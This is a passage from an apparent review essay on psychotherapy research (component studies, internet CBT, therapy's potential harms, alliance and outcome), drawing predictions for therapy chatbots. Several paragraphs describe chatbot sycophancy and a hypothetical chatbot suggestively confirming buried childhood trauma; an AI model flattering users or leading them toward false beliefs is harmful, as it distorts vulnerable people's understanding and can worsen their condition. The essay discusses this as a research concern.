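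Different treatments may also work in different ways, like the two blood pressure drugs. This could easily happen in depression, because thinking, behaviour and relationships affect one another. For example, a man who thinks nobody likes him may stop thinking so after he starts seeing friends again, or he may stop thinking so first and then start seeing them.

Finally, an average effect doesn't show which patients benefited. Suppose one therapy has an effect of 0.8 on half of all patients and none on the rest, and a second therapy does the same for the other half. Both will show an average effect of 0.4, and a trial comparing them will find no difference, even though each patient would benefit from only one of them.

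### Taking a treatment apart

Component studies avoid some of these problems by changing one part of a treatment and keeping the rest. In a dismantling study, one group gets the full treatment and another gets it without a technique thought to be important. In an additive study, one group gets an established treatment and another gets the same treatment plus something extra. Both groups in each study have therapists, regular sessions and a believable explanation, so a difference in outcome should come from the technique.

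In the best-known example, a 1996 study of CBT for depression, Neil Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned patients to behavioural activation alone, behavioural activation plus skills for dealing with automatic negative thoughts, or the complete therapy, which also worked on the deep beliefs that its inventors considered the real target. The three groups did about equally well at the end of treatment and later.

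Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, treated this as strong evidence against specific factors, since the supposedly decisive ingredient of the most established psychotherapy had added nothing. They then combined 27 comparisons of this kind from the 1990s. The fuller treatments did worse by 0.20 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant (the confidence interval ran from 0.54 worse to 0.15 better). The results also varied no more than chance would predict. Ahn and Wampold took this as evidence that the set did not contain a few powerful techniques among many useless ones, although they conceded that their test could miss such variation when studies are small. They concluded that the benefits of therapy probably come from common factors.

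The Jacobson study does not show that techniques are irrelevant, because the stripped-down group still received behavioural activation, which is a technique. The result fits equally well with the idea that activation produces most of the benefit of CBT and the other components add little. Many clinicians drew this second conclusion, and the study helped to revive behavioural treatments for depression. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) illustrates the general point with cancer treatment. If chemotherapy and radiation together work no better than either alone, it does not follow that the benefit came from the doctor's manner.

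Bell and her co-authors gathered 66 component studies with 3,244 participants, including the ones from 2001. They separated additive from dismantling studies, and measures of the problem under treatment from more general measures. They also looked at what happened after treatment ended. A positive number means that the fuller treatment did better:

| | End of treatment | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
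| Technique added, target problem | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Technique added, other measures | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Technique removed, target problem | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Technique removed, other measures | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Only the two figures in the first row are statistically significant. Without one unusual study, the 0.28 falls to 0.24. If we count the better half of all outcomes as successes, an effect of 0.24 means 56% success with the extra technique and 44% without it. Extra therapy time does not explain the result at the end of treatment, because the effect was the same whether researchers added sessions or fitted the new technique into the existing ones. After treatment, the people who had received the extra technique kept improving, while the others mostly stayed the same. We would expect this if the first group had learned something they could keep using.

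One possible reason that adding a technique helped while removing one did no harm is that researchers usually add techniques they think work and remove techniques they suspect don't. Ten of the 30 dismantling studies concerned eye movement desensitisation, and many seemed designed to show that the eye movements were unnecessary. Those ten averaged −0.02, so the eye movements apparently were unnecessary, which makes it harder to attribute the therapy's advantage over CBT to its most distinctive technique. But the other 20 dismantling studies averaged only 0.01, so the eye movement studies don't fully explain the difference. Researchers' hopes for the techniques they added may also have raised the results of the additive studies.

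The studies were also small, with an average of 23 people in each group, enough to detect only effects of 0.84 or larger. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 would take about 802 people in each group, which Bell and colleagues considered practically impossible for psychotherapy.

Later analyses had mixed results. According to Cuijpers and colleagues, a reanalysis with different statistical methods failed to reproduce the long-term effect. But a third meta-analysis, limited to 16 studies of depression treatments, found that full treatments beat reduced ones by an effect size of 0.21. Three of those studies added behavioural activation to cognitive restructuring and showed a significant benefit when pooled. Only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias.

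One more technique seems to add between 0 and 0.3 to a treatment that already contains others. We can learn little from this about the value of the first technique, because almost every component study gives all its groups at least one. To judge that value, it helps to look at a treatment that consists almost entirely of techniques.

### Therapy without a therapist

In self-guided internet CBT, the user works alone through online lessons and exercises, such as filling in an activity diary or planning a walk, and nobody reads what she writes. In the guided version, a therapist or coach also sends her short messages about her progress. Comparing the two comes close to separating the effects of CBT's techniques from the effects of the relationship.

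In *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in the Treatment of Depressive Symptoms* (2017), Karyotaki, Riper and colleagues combined the individual records of 3,876 people with depressive symptoms from 13 trials. The self-guided programmes had an effect size of 0.27 compared with controls that included waiting lists and usual care. For every eight people who used a programme, one more responded than would have under the control conditions. Users who completed more of the programme improved more.

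An effect of 0.27 is small, but it is evidence against the stronger versions of the relationship view. Laska, Gurman and Wampold listed an emotionally charged bond with a therapist among the *necessary* ingredients of therapy, yet users of self-guided CBT improved without a therapist. This shows that people can get some of the benefit of therapy without the relationship. It cannot prove that techniques work in the way their inventors believe, because the programmes also contained an explanation of the problem, a reason for hope and a push towards healthy action, which are common factors even when delivered as text.

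Guidance from a person still adds a small benefit to internet CBT for depression. In a 2021 network meta-analysis of individual records from 39 trials, Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues found that people with guidance finished 0.8 points lower than people without it on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. With a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, the effect size is about 0.15. The advantage was small for people with mild symptoms and larger for people with more severe ones, and it was no longer significant six months or a year after the start.

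The usual explanation is "supportive accountability", a term David Mohr, Pim Cuijpers and Kenneth Lehman used in 2011. People are more likely to finish an exercise if someone they regard as competent and well-meaning expects them to do it and will ask about it. A weekly message may be enough. If this is right, the coach helps mainly by getting the client to do the exercises, although the same figures would also fit the idea that a little human warmth helps directly.

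Programmes for other conditions often include a coach from the start. *App offers treatment for obsessive compulsive disorder*, from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes a randomised trial of 12 weeks of app-based CBT with a digital coach. Of the people who completed the programme, 65% improved significantly and 26% went into remission. The hospital group gives 60% to 80% as the usual range for CBT. The app's figure excludes people who dropped out, and in self-help programmes they are likely to be the ones who were benefiting least.

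Human guidance is also the expensive part. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* that therapists spend much of their time reading what clients have written and drafting replies, which limits how many people they can treat. A language model could write those messages for almost nothing. It is less certain that it could also create the accountability, because it is easy to skip an exercise if nobody will be disappointed. Herbener and Damholdt (2025) argue in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* that clients follow a human therapist's advice partly because society recognises therapists as healthcare professionals, and that a "credibility gap" may appear when software takes over the role.

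Almost all of this evidence is about fixed lessons rather than chatbots. The American Psychoanalytic Association's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 176 trials of mental health apps, in which 48% of the apps used CBT but only 5% used a chatbot.

### What the view predicts for chatbots

The main prediction is that a chatbot that takes users through a structured treatment will help them more than one that offers general conversation, even when users find both equally warm and credible. The relationship view predicts that both will help equally in that case.

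The content of the conversation matters more here than the type of product. A user who asks a general assistant for help with depression may well receive a decent version of behavioural activation, while a badly designed therapy chatbot may offer little beyond sympathy. The cleanest test would be an additive study that compared the same model, with the same manner, with and without the exercises. The difference would probably be modest. Structured therapies outperformed supportive therapy by an effect size of about 0.2 in the trials as a whole, and by hardly anything where supportive therapy was not the control condition. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 390 users in each group. Psychotherapy researchers could rarely run a study that large, but a company with millions of users could do so easily.

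Benefit should also depend on the exercises people do, not the hours they spend talking. The 2017 figures on self-guided CBT fit this, but they are weak evidence because people who are already recovering have more energy for exercises. Stronger evidence would come from randomly giving some users more exercises or better reminders and checking whether they improve more. The improvement should be largest in the problem the exercise targets, and some of it should remain after people stop using the chatbot.

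Companions that offer conversation without technique should bring little lasting change. A depressed person may well feel better during an evening on the sofa with a companion app, but the loop that behavioural activation tries to break continues. The poor results of befriending in psychosis also support this view. The prediction is less clear for people whose main problem is a lack of company, because conversation addresses that problem directly, at least while it lasts.

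### How well chatbots deliver the techniques

All of this assumes that a chatbot can deliver a technique competently. Trainers of human therapists check competence by having experts rate recorded sessions on a standard scale, and researchers have begun to evaluate chatbots the same way.

Psychiatric News (2025) describes an early comparison in which ChatGPT-3.5 and a psychiatrist experienced in CBT each held a 45-minute text session with the same role-playing patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees rated the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. The psychiatrist was rated very skilful by 43% of them, and 16% gave ChatGPT a similar rating. The comparison involved only one psychiatrist, one role-playing patient and a model that first appeared in 2022, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

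*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by the Aarhus University psychologist Arthur Bran Herbener and his colleagues, is a more informative study. They gave 65 university students a single 30-minute session of CBT with a chatbot, according to Dolan (2026) in the PsyPost article *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. The students had real but fairly mild problems, such as worrying, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and steered the chatbot from getting acquainted to explaining the problem, trying a technique and closing the session. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which runs from 0 to 66, with 40 as the minimum for competence.

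The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. For comparison, the researchers collected 18 earlier studies that rated human therapists on the same scale.

- Human therapists averaged 40.3, and the chatbot's adjusted score was 38.1, a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations.
- Against the six human studies of high quality, the chatbot was only 0.08 behind, which was not a significant difference.
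- Against five studies of medium quality, it was 0.52 ahead.

The average human therapist in these studies therefore barely passed. The chatbot's rank depends heavily on which humans it is compared with, and six studies are too few to establish that it was as good as the human therapists. The comparison is also indirect, because the human therapists had different clients and different raters. The chatbot's raters knew they were reading a machine's sessions, and they used a scale designed for audio and video recordings.

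The chatbot did better than human therapists at general skills, such as expressing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse at the skills specific to CBT. It often failed to find the belief behind a student's problem, to lead the student to discover something for herself, or to adapt a technique to her. It could follow the outline of a session, but it was unreliable at the skills that, according to the technique view, make therapy work.

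Herbener told Dolan that such scales may also miss weaknesses that human therapists rarely have. He mentioned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Sycophancy is a particular problem for cognitive restructuring, which requires the therapist to question the client's beliefs. He also warned that visible skill does not guarantee effectiveness, and a single session with mildly distressed students cannot show whether anyone got better.

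*TherapyGym* (2026) suggests another weakness. It tested eight language models as therapists for simulated patients, based on ten patient files, and used another model to score the conversations on a related scale. All eight struggled to set an agenda and assign homework. The therapist had only five turns in each conversation, which leaves little room for either, and a model's scores are not equivalent to an expert's. Even so, leaving out homework is a serious omission. In behavioural activation, for example, the treatment consists of activities the patient does between sessions, such as a scheduled walk, and the session is for planning them.

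Developers can probably fix this fault by instructing a model to end each conversation with a task and to begin the next by asking how it went. Making the model choose the right task will be harder, because that depends on what is keeping the user's problem going, and the Aarhus chatbot was unreliable at finding that out.

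## The case that psychological help can harm

The relationship view and the technique view give different explanations of why therapy helps, and neither explains much about the people who finish it worse off than they began. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2019) reports that these people make up 3% to 10% of clients in large studies. A third reading of the evidence is that the treatment itself causes some of these cases, because a conversation that can change how people feel can also make them feel worse.

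### Worse after therapy, and worse because of it

Several different things can go wrong in therapy. Take again the woman who avoids the underground because of her panic attacks.

- Non-response means that she finishes treatment and still avoids the underground as much as before.
- Deterioration means that she finishes with worse symptoms, and now avoids buses too. The therapy may have caused this, or she may have lost her job in the meantime.
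- A side effect is an unwanted result of treatment done properly. Her heart pounds while she rides three stops with her therapist, and she sleeps badly the night before.
- A malpractice effect comes from treatment done badly, for example if the therapist makes fun of her fear.
- Iatrogenic harm is a worsening that the treatment itself caused. Curran, Parry and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Therapy Harm?*, add that the effect must last, which rules out one bad night.

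Iatrogenic harm, meaning harm caused by treatment, is hard to establish because it depends on how the client would have done without treatment. Suppose two clients start at 20 points on a depression questionnaire. The first ends at 24 but would have reached 28 without therapy, so therapy helped her even though she got worse. The second ends at 15 but would have reached 10 on his own, so he improved less than he would have without therapy. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld, in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007), counts slowed recovery as harm and points out that deterioration rates include people like the first client but miss people like the second.

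The best evidence therefore comes from randomised trials that count how many people in each group end up worse. Lilienfeld found few good estimates of this kind.

### Why the figures run from 5% to 50.9%

Two often-quoted figures on the negative effects of therapy differ by a factor of ten. Crawford, Thana and colleagues (2016), in *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment*, surveyed people whom 184 state-funded services in England and Wales were treating for anxiety or depression. Of the 14,587 respondents, 5.2% agreed that they had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment", and a further 7.7% were unsure. Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2019), in *The Negative Effects Questionnaire*, asked 564 people who had taken part in trials of CBT, mostly over the internet or in virtual reality, for problems such as spider phobia, social anxiety and loneliness.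 They report that 50.9% had experienced some negative effect. (They also give the number as 281 people, which would be 49.8%.)

Most of the gap comes from what the two studies asked. Before the British survey, the researchers interviewed patients who had had bad experiences in therapy. These patients distinguished temporary upset from lasting damage, so the survey asked only about lasting effects. Rozental and colleagues used a checklist of 32 possible effects, such as sleeping worse or feeling more anxious, and counted anyone who reported at least one. Someone who slept badly for a week before facing a spider would count toward the 50.9% but probably not the 5.2%.

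The rate of reported harm also depends on which patients are asked. In *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions*, McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues (2021) asked the question from the British survey to patients of specialist mental health services, whose problems tend to be more severe or complicated. Of 662 respondents, 14.1% reported lasting bad effects. In both surveys, fewer than one in five patients responded, and those with a grievance may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

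The reported rate of negative effects also depends on whether people have to attribute them to the therapy. For *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021) interviewed 244 people from a random German sample who had been in therapy within the previous six years. On a 20-item version of the same checklist, 83.2% had experienced at least one negative effect, but only 56.6% attributed at least one to the therapy.

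Unpleasant experiences during therapy are a poor guide to who gets worse. In Verkooyen, Broers and Dandachi-FitzGerald's *No pain, no gain revisited* (2024), 69% of Dutch outpatients reported a negative experience halfway through treatment. By the end, half of the 80 patients analysed had clearly improved and only one had clearly deteriorated, although the analysis left out 50 of the 130 participants, mostly because they had not completed every questionnaire. *Efficacy of internet-delivered acceptance and commitment therapy for severe health anxiety* compared an online treatment with an online discussion forum. In the treatment group, 79% reported a negative effect that they blamed on the treatment, compared with 46% in the forum group. But nobody's symptoms deteriorated in the treatment group, while five of the 43 people in the forum group got worse. People will feel more discomfort when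 treatment involves facing what they fear than when they can avoid it.

Software produces similar numbers. Baumeister, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Without Cost?*, tested an online depression programme that people used without a therapist. Between 22% and 68% of users reported negative effects, depending on the kind of effect, and the most common complaints were about the programme itself, for instance that it did not address their personal problems. These complaints had no detectable influence on how much users improved. (In *Anna vs. Judith*, a 2026 trial of AI-delivered therapy for social anxiety, 69% of 45 respondents reported a negative effect that they blamed on the treatment.)

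So the higher figures mostly measure discomfort, and the 5.2% is the share of patients who believe therapy damaged them. None of the surveys had an untreated group, so they cannot show how often therapy damages patients.

### Boys, accident victims and recovered memories

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician at Harvard, began the first randomised trial of a programme to keep children out of crime. The trial, called the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, assigned 506 boys either to a control group or to a programme of counselling and individual help that resembled modern mentoring. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* describes the follow-ups. Those in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. Another in the late 1970s, when the men were about 47, found that those who had received help were more likely than the controls to have committed two or more crimes.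 They were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism and mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to work in less prestigious jobs.

Because the boys were assigned to groups at random, their backgrounds are unlikely to explain the differences between the groups. Chance is more likely to explain some of them, since researchers who compare people on many outcomes will find a few differences by accident, but it is less convincing when so many point the same way. According to Verkooyen and colleagues, the investigators suspected that the programme's summer camps did the harm, because troubled boys could have encouraged one another's bad behaviour there. If so, the counselling itself was ineffective rather than harmful.

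The second case is closer to what a chatbot might do. Critical incident stress debriefing, which is meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, is usually a single group session of three or four hours, held one to three days after an accident or disaster. The leader urges people to talk through their feelings about the event, tells them which stress symptoms they are likely to develop, and discourages anyone from leaving early. Lilienfeld cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which the effect on symptoms was −0.11, meaning people did slightly worse with debriefing than without it.

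Two trials with long follow-ups are more worrying than that average. In 1997 Jonathan Bisson and colleagues reported on 133 burns patients, some of whom they had randomly assigned to a debriefing, alone or with a partner. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others. By chance, the debriefed group had started with worse burns and more symptoms, which could explain part of the gap. In the other trial, road accident victims who had been debriefed had more psychological symptoms overall and more anxiety about travelling after three years than those who had not, but no more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A third trial, published in 2006, found no overall effect at any point up to six months. People who had been very agitated at the start did worse with debriefing, but only at the six-week check, and the researchers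 had not planned that comparison.

Most people who go through debriefing still find it helpful. Lilienfeld attributes this to natural recovery, since at least three quarters of people exposed to trauma never develop post-traumatic stress disorder. They feel better as the weeks pass and credit the session, but they cannot know whether they might have recovered faster without it.

Recovered-memory therapists believed that patients had buried memories of childhood abuse and needed to retrieve them, so they used hypnosis, guided imagery and repeated prompting. In the mid-1990s, about a quarter of therapists with doctorates regularly used at least two such techniques with female clients. Some clients then reported for the first time that relatives had abused them. Others reported memories of satanic rituals, past lives or abduction by aliens, which is good evidence that the techniques can produce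 convincing memories of things that never happened. Families faced thousands of accusations that nobody could corroborate.

There are no controlled trials of this therapy, and running one would be unethical. In legal claims from Washington State, the number of clients with suicidal thoughts rose nearly sevenfold during therapy, and psychiatric hospital admissions rose more than fivefold. But people who file legal claims are not typical clients, and there was no comparison group. It is also unclear whether some of the recovered memories were genuine. The case against the therapy rests instead on the fact that something otherwise very rare suddenly appeared soon after the therapy began.

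### Lilienfeld's list and the re-examination

Lilienfeld put debriefing and recovered-memory techniques on a provisional list of twelve potentially harmful therapies. A treatment qualified only if it had caused lasting harm to clients or others, such as their relatives, and independent teams had found the same harm. He considered ten of the treatments probably harmful to some people and the other two possibly harmful.

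| Treatment | Harm | Main evidence in 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical incident stress debriefing | More post-traumatic symptoms | Randomised trials |
| Scared Straight (prison visits to deter teenagers from crime) | More conduct problems | Randomised trials |
| Facilitated communication (guiding an autistic child's hand over a keyboard) | False accusations of abuse | Case reports |
| Attachment therapies such as "rebirthing" | Injury and death of children | Case reports |
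| Recovered-memory techniques | False memories of trauma | Case reports |
| Therapy aimed at multiple personalities | New personalities | Case reports |
| Grief counselling after a normal bereavement | More depression | Meta-analysis |
| Expressive therapies (releasing strong emotions) | Worse painful emotions | Randomised trials |
| Boot camps for conduct disorder | More conduct problems | Meta-analysis |
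| DARE (police officers teaching children about drugs) | More drinking and smoking | Randomised trials |
| Peer groups for conduct disorder | More conduct problems | Non-randomised studies |
| Relaxation for people prone to panic | Panic attacks | Single-case experiments |

The evidence of harm is much stronger for some programs than for others. Scared Straight raised the odds of offending by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 across seven studies. Nine boot camp studies found benefit, eight found harm and twelve found neither.

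The evidence of harm is weakest for grief counselling. Across 23 randomised trials, it had a small positive average effect of 0.13. The case for harm came from an estimate that 38% of clients would have done better untreated. The analyst had to infer this from group statistics, because no one can observe how a treated client would have done without treatment.

Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, re-examined the data behind the list, extracting over 560 statistical results from more than 70 reports. They checked whether the original researchers had reported the results correctly, whether the studies were large enough, whether there were suspiciously many significant findings, and whether the numbers favoured harm over no effect or benefit. Most of the checks were inconclusive. The evidence of harm was most consistent for debriefing and Scared Straight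 (University of Kansas, *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'*). Grief counselling and DARE appeared unlikely to cause harm. Grief counselling may even help, but there is no good evidence that DARE does anything for pupils. There was too little data to judge several other treatments, including boot camps.

This method relies on statistics from studies, so it can do little to establish whether recovered-memory techniques cause harm, because the evidence on them consists of case reports. Among the treatments it could judge, the re-examination leaves a shorter list of potentially harmful ones than Lilienfeld's. It also shows that a plausible explanation of harm can be wrong, and that caution applies to the mechanisms described next.

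### How sympathetic conversation might do damage

Psychological help may do harm when it leads people to relive a painful event too soon or to stop halfway. Lilienfeld suggests that debriefing stirs up fear and then ends before the fear subsides. Exposure therapy for trauma also makes symptoms worse at first in perhaps 10% to 20% of clients, but they go on to improve as much as other clients, presumably because the therapist continues until the fear fades. In one trial of expressive therapy, 19% of clients deteriorated, compared with 5% in cognitive therapy. However, 19% also deteriorated in a group that only received a self-help book, so the difference may reflect the benefits of cognitive therapy more than any damage from expressing emotion. Lilienfeld calls these explanations conjectural. If he is right about debriefing, a chatbot would have trouble avoiding the same problem, because a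 user can start describing an assault and close the app while their fear is still high, and nobody will call the next day to check on them.

Suggestion has better support, from evidence on multiple personalities as well as recovered memories. Only about 20% of patients diagnosed with multiple personalities show clearly separate ones before treatment. In the rest they emerge during therapy, often with therapists who use hypnosis and address the supposed personalities by name. Laboratory volunteers can readily reproduce the main features of the condition when given the right cues, although these therapists say they are discovering what was already there. Debriefing may also work partly by suggestion, since the leader tells people which symptoms to expect. People can cause harm in this way without bad intentions. A chatbot that asks whether a user's unhappiness might come from something in childhood,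 and then treats every vague answer as confirmation, would be doing what recovered-memory therapists did. Sycophancy would add to the danger if the user already had a theory of her own.

Clinicians have long believed that reassurance can feed anxiety. A man who fears he has a brain tumour asks his wife whether his headache is serious. She says no, and he feels better for an hour, but then the doubt returns and he asks again. The relief encourages him to keep asking, so he never learns that the doubt would have faded by itself. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder usually ask families to stop answering such questions. A chatbot, unlike a relative, can keep answering them without getting tired. There is better evidence that reassurance fails to last than that it does harm. In 2013 Alexandra Rolfe and Christopher Burton reviewed trials of medical tests in patients who were unlikely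 to be seriously ill, and found that the tests hardly reduced worry about illness or general anxiety, but did not increase them either. The five people who deteriorated in the health anxiety forum may have been reassuring or alarming each other, but the trial had no untreated group, so they might have got worse anyway.

Rumination means going over one's problems and feelings repeatedly without resolving them. When friends do this together, psychologists call it co-rumination. In a study published in 2007, Amanda Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller followed 813 children and adolescents for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start became more depressed and anxious, and also felt closer to their friends. Boys who co-ruminated felt closer to their friends but did not become more depressed or anxious. The researchers did not assign anyone to co-ruminate, so something else about these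 girls could explain the result. If the effect is real, it counts against the relationship view, because the same conversations that strengthened the bond made the girls feel worse. A companion app that encourages a user to talk about a break-up every evening could have both effects.

The last mechanism is dependence on the helper. *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* analysed the answers of 653 people and found that dependence was one of six kinds of negative effect. It seems to be rare in ordinary therapy, since few of the Germans whom Strauss and colleagues interviewed reported it, although those who did usually blamed the treatment. But ordinary therapy takes about an hour a week and comes to an end. Companion apps have neither limit, so we can infer little about them from these findings.

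Some of the harm that human therapists do would not carry over to chatbots. In the German survey, one respondent reported sexual assault, one reported physical assault and one reported a breach of confidentiality. Of these, a chatbot can commit only the breach of confidentiality. Lilienfeld also cites evidence that clients of cold, unempathic therapists are more likely to deteriorate, but people don't usually complain that chatbots are cold. Chatbots could still make hurtful remarks, and 16.8% of the survey's respondents had felt violated by something their therapist said.

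### Therapy also prevents people from getting worse

The main objection to the harm view is that people get worse without therapy too, and more often. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018) combined 18 randomised trials that counted how many people deteriorated. Patients in therapy were 61% less likely to deteriorate than patients in the control groups (risk ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.57). The median deterioration rate in the therapy groups was 4%, and treating 20 people prevented one case of deterioration.

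The result also holds without a therapist. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren et al., 2018) examined the individual records of 3,805 people with depressive symptoms from 13 trials. Among those who used a programme on their own, 5.8% deteriorated, compared with 9.1% of the controls, which means one case of deterioration was prevented for every 30 users. This is probably the most relevant figure for chatbots, since it comes from people working alone with software. It suggests that withholding such help because a few users get worse would, on average, leave more people worse off.

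All of this is consistent with the view that psychological help can harm, because these are net figures. Suppose that nine people out of 100 would deteriorate without treatment. One programme prevents three of them from deteriorating and harms nobody, while another prevents six from deteriorating but harms three people who would otherwise have been fine. Six people end up worse off in each programme, so a trial that counts only how many people deteriorated would produce the same result for both.

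If a treatment helps some people and harms others, outcomes should vary more in the treatment group than in the control group. Verkooyen and colleagues describe an early review of seven studies that found this pattern, with more improvement and more deterioration among treated patients. But outcomes also vary more when a treatment helps some people a lot and others only a little, so the pattern at most suggests harm.

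The figures may also be incomplete. Only 6% of the trials comparing therapy for depression with a control condition reported data on deterioration. Researchers whose treatment made patients worse may have been less inclined to report it, and patients who feel worse may drop out before the final questionnaire.

Still, the objection is strong for established treatments for depression, because a reduction of 61% would be surprising if they often caused harm. Depressed patients in trials have an illness that may well persist, and they receive a structured treatment for it. The objection doesn't extend to debriefing, which went to everyone who had been through a bad event. Most of them would have recovered by themselves, so debriefing could prevent little illness and could disrupt many recoveries. Many people who talk to a general assistant about a bad week are in the same position as the people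 who were debriefed. However, help isn't always harmful to people who would recover without it. Grief counselling clients were often recovering by themselves too, and the counselling probably did them no harm.

### Predictions for chatbots

If the harm view is right, a minority of users will get worse because of a chatbot even if the average user improves. Average scores don't show this, so researchers have to count the people who deteriorate and compare them with a control group. A higher rate of deterioration among chatbot users would strongly support the view, but a trial needs about 1,200 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 6%. If chatbots resemble self-guided internet CBT, depressed users as a whole should deteriorate less often than the control group, and any harm will show up only in particular groups or uses.

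A second prediction from these mechanisms is that the risk is concentrated among people in the first days after a trauma, people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder who ask the same question repeatedly, and people who spend their evenings going over a grievance. Even advice that looks harmless may suit some users badly. Lilienfeld cites an experiment in which 31% of people with generalised anxiety became more tense during a relaxation exercise and 54% during meditation, though he adds that the experimenters had not given them time to get used to either.

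Research on human therapy offers weaker evidence about which people are likely to be harmed than about which uses are likely to be harmful. In the survey by Crawford and colleagues, 12% of Asian and 10% of Black respondents reported lasting bad effects, compared with 5% of white respondents. The rate was 8% among people who weren't sure what kind of therapy they had received. These figures describe what patients believed, and the researchers had no information about diagnoses. Karyotaki and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted deterioration in internet CBT and found none. A developer who screens users at the start might therefore miss most of the harm. The evidence better supports watching for what users do, such as asking for the same reassurance ten times in a day.

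The third prediction is that harm will go unnoticed unless someone measures it. Psychotherapy has a poor record of measuring it. Verkooyen and colleagues cite a review in which only 28 of 132 trials gave any information about adverse events, although a more recent review found that 60% of published preregistered trials reported on harm. *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Bystedt, Rozental and colleagues, 2014) reports that many clinicians have no training in recognising negative effects. INPSY's *How to ask about the negative effects of psychotherapy?* (2025) notes that clients sometimes keep bad experiences from their therapists. Fewer clients deteriorate when therapists get regular questionnaire results and a warning that a client is off track, and Lilienfeld puts the reduction at 4% to 8%.

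A chatbot company will usually have plenty of data on how much people use its product and how they rate it. Such data would not have revealed the harm from debriefing, since most participants considered it helpful, and heavy use could be a sign of either benefit or dependence. A pleasant treatment that doesn't work can also do indirect harm. Lilienfeld describes people who had lived with a disabling fear of heights for decades, after trying treatments poorly suited to it, and who then recovered with less than three hours of exposure. The earlier treatments had not made them worse, so a count of patients who deteriorated would have missed them.

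## Whether the bond causes improvement, and whether a chatbot can supply it

The relationship view relies heavily on the correlation of .278 between alliance and outcome, but that correlation could arise even if the alliance helped nobody. Suppose a client's depression starts to lift in the second week for reasons unrelated to her therapist. She will probably think highly of him and still be well when treatment ends. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which people who improved early finished 0.8 standard deviations better off than people who did not. If early improvement produces both the high alliance rating and the good outcome, making users feel close to a chatbot will not make them better.

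### Five criteria for a cause

In their 2019 review, Cuijpers and colleagues set out what researchers would have to show before they could call anything in therapy a working mechanism. Applied to the alliance, the criteria are:

- Order in time: the alliance improves first, and symptoms improve afterwards.
- Dose and response: a bigger improvement in the alliance goes with a bigger improvement in symptoms.
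- No third variable: nothing else, such as the client's general ability to get on with people, produces both.
- Experiments: when researchers deliberately strengthen the alliance, clients do better.
- Theory: there is a plausible account of how the alliance changes symptoms.

The review concludes that no common factor, such as the relationship, and no specific factor, such as a technique, meets all five criteria. It describes 35 studies of therapy for depression that tested 39 possible mechanisms, mostly ones through which CBT is supposed to work, such as changes in negative thinking. About half of the studies found no sign that the mechanism accounted for any of the benefit.

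Ordinary trials can't show whether the alliance causes improvement. People on a waiting list have no therapist and therefore no alliance, so researchers can only compare treated clients with one another. Cuijpers and colleagues describe an experiment that would help, in which some therapists would keep the alliance steady while others strengthened it. The difficulty is mainly ethical, because half of the clients would have a therapist who had been told not to improve the relationship.

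### Comparing clients with themselves

Without such an experiment, the best available evidence comes from following the same patients from session to session. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues collected such records for 5,350 patients from 17 datasets in nine countries, covering the first seven sessions of therapy. Patients usually rated their symptoms at the start of each session and the alliance at the end.

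Most alliance research compares different people. Suppose Maria usually rates her alliance with her therapist 6 out of 7 and Tom rates his 4, and Maria recovers but Tom does not. The alliance may be the reason, but Maria may also have been less ill, had a kinder family, or got on well with everybody. Other studies compare Tom with himself. He gives a 4 after most sessions but a 5 after the third, and at the start of the fourth his symptoms are milder than usual for him. His personality, family and medical history can't explain the change, because they were the same in the weeks when he gave a 4. This comparison rules out every factor that stays constant, including those nobody measured. The timing also supports the alliance as a cause, because the higher rating came before the drop in symptoms.

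The researchers found effects in both directions:

| Change within the same patient | What followed | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better alliance than usual | Milder symptoms at the start of the next session | −0.065 | −0.092 to −0.038 |
| Worse symptoms than usual | Weaker alliance at the end of that session | −0.148 | −0.215 to −0.081 |

Both estimates are in standard deviations of a patient's own scores. If Tom's weekly depression scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, an alliance one standard deviation better than his usual one predicts a score about a quarter of a point lower at the next session. We can't conclude that symptoms affect the alliance more than the alliance affects symptoms, because the estimate of symptoms' effect on the alliance covers a 50-minute session, while the estimate of the alliance's effect on symptoms covers a week.

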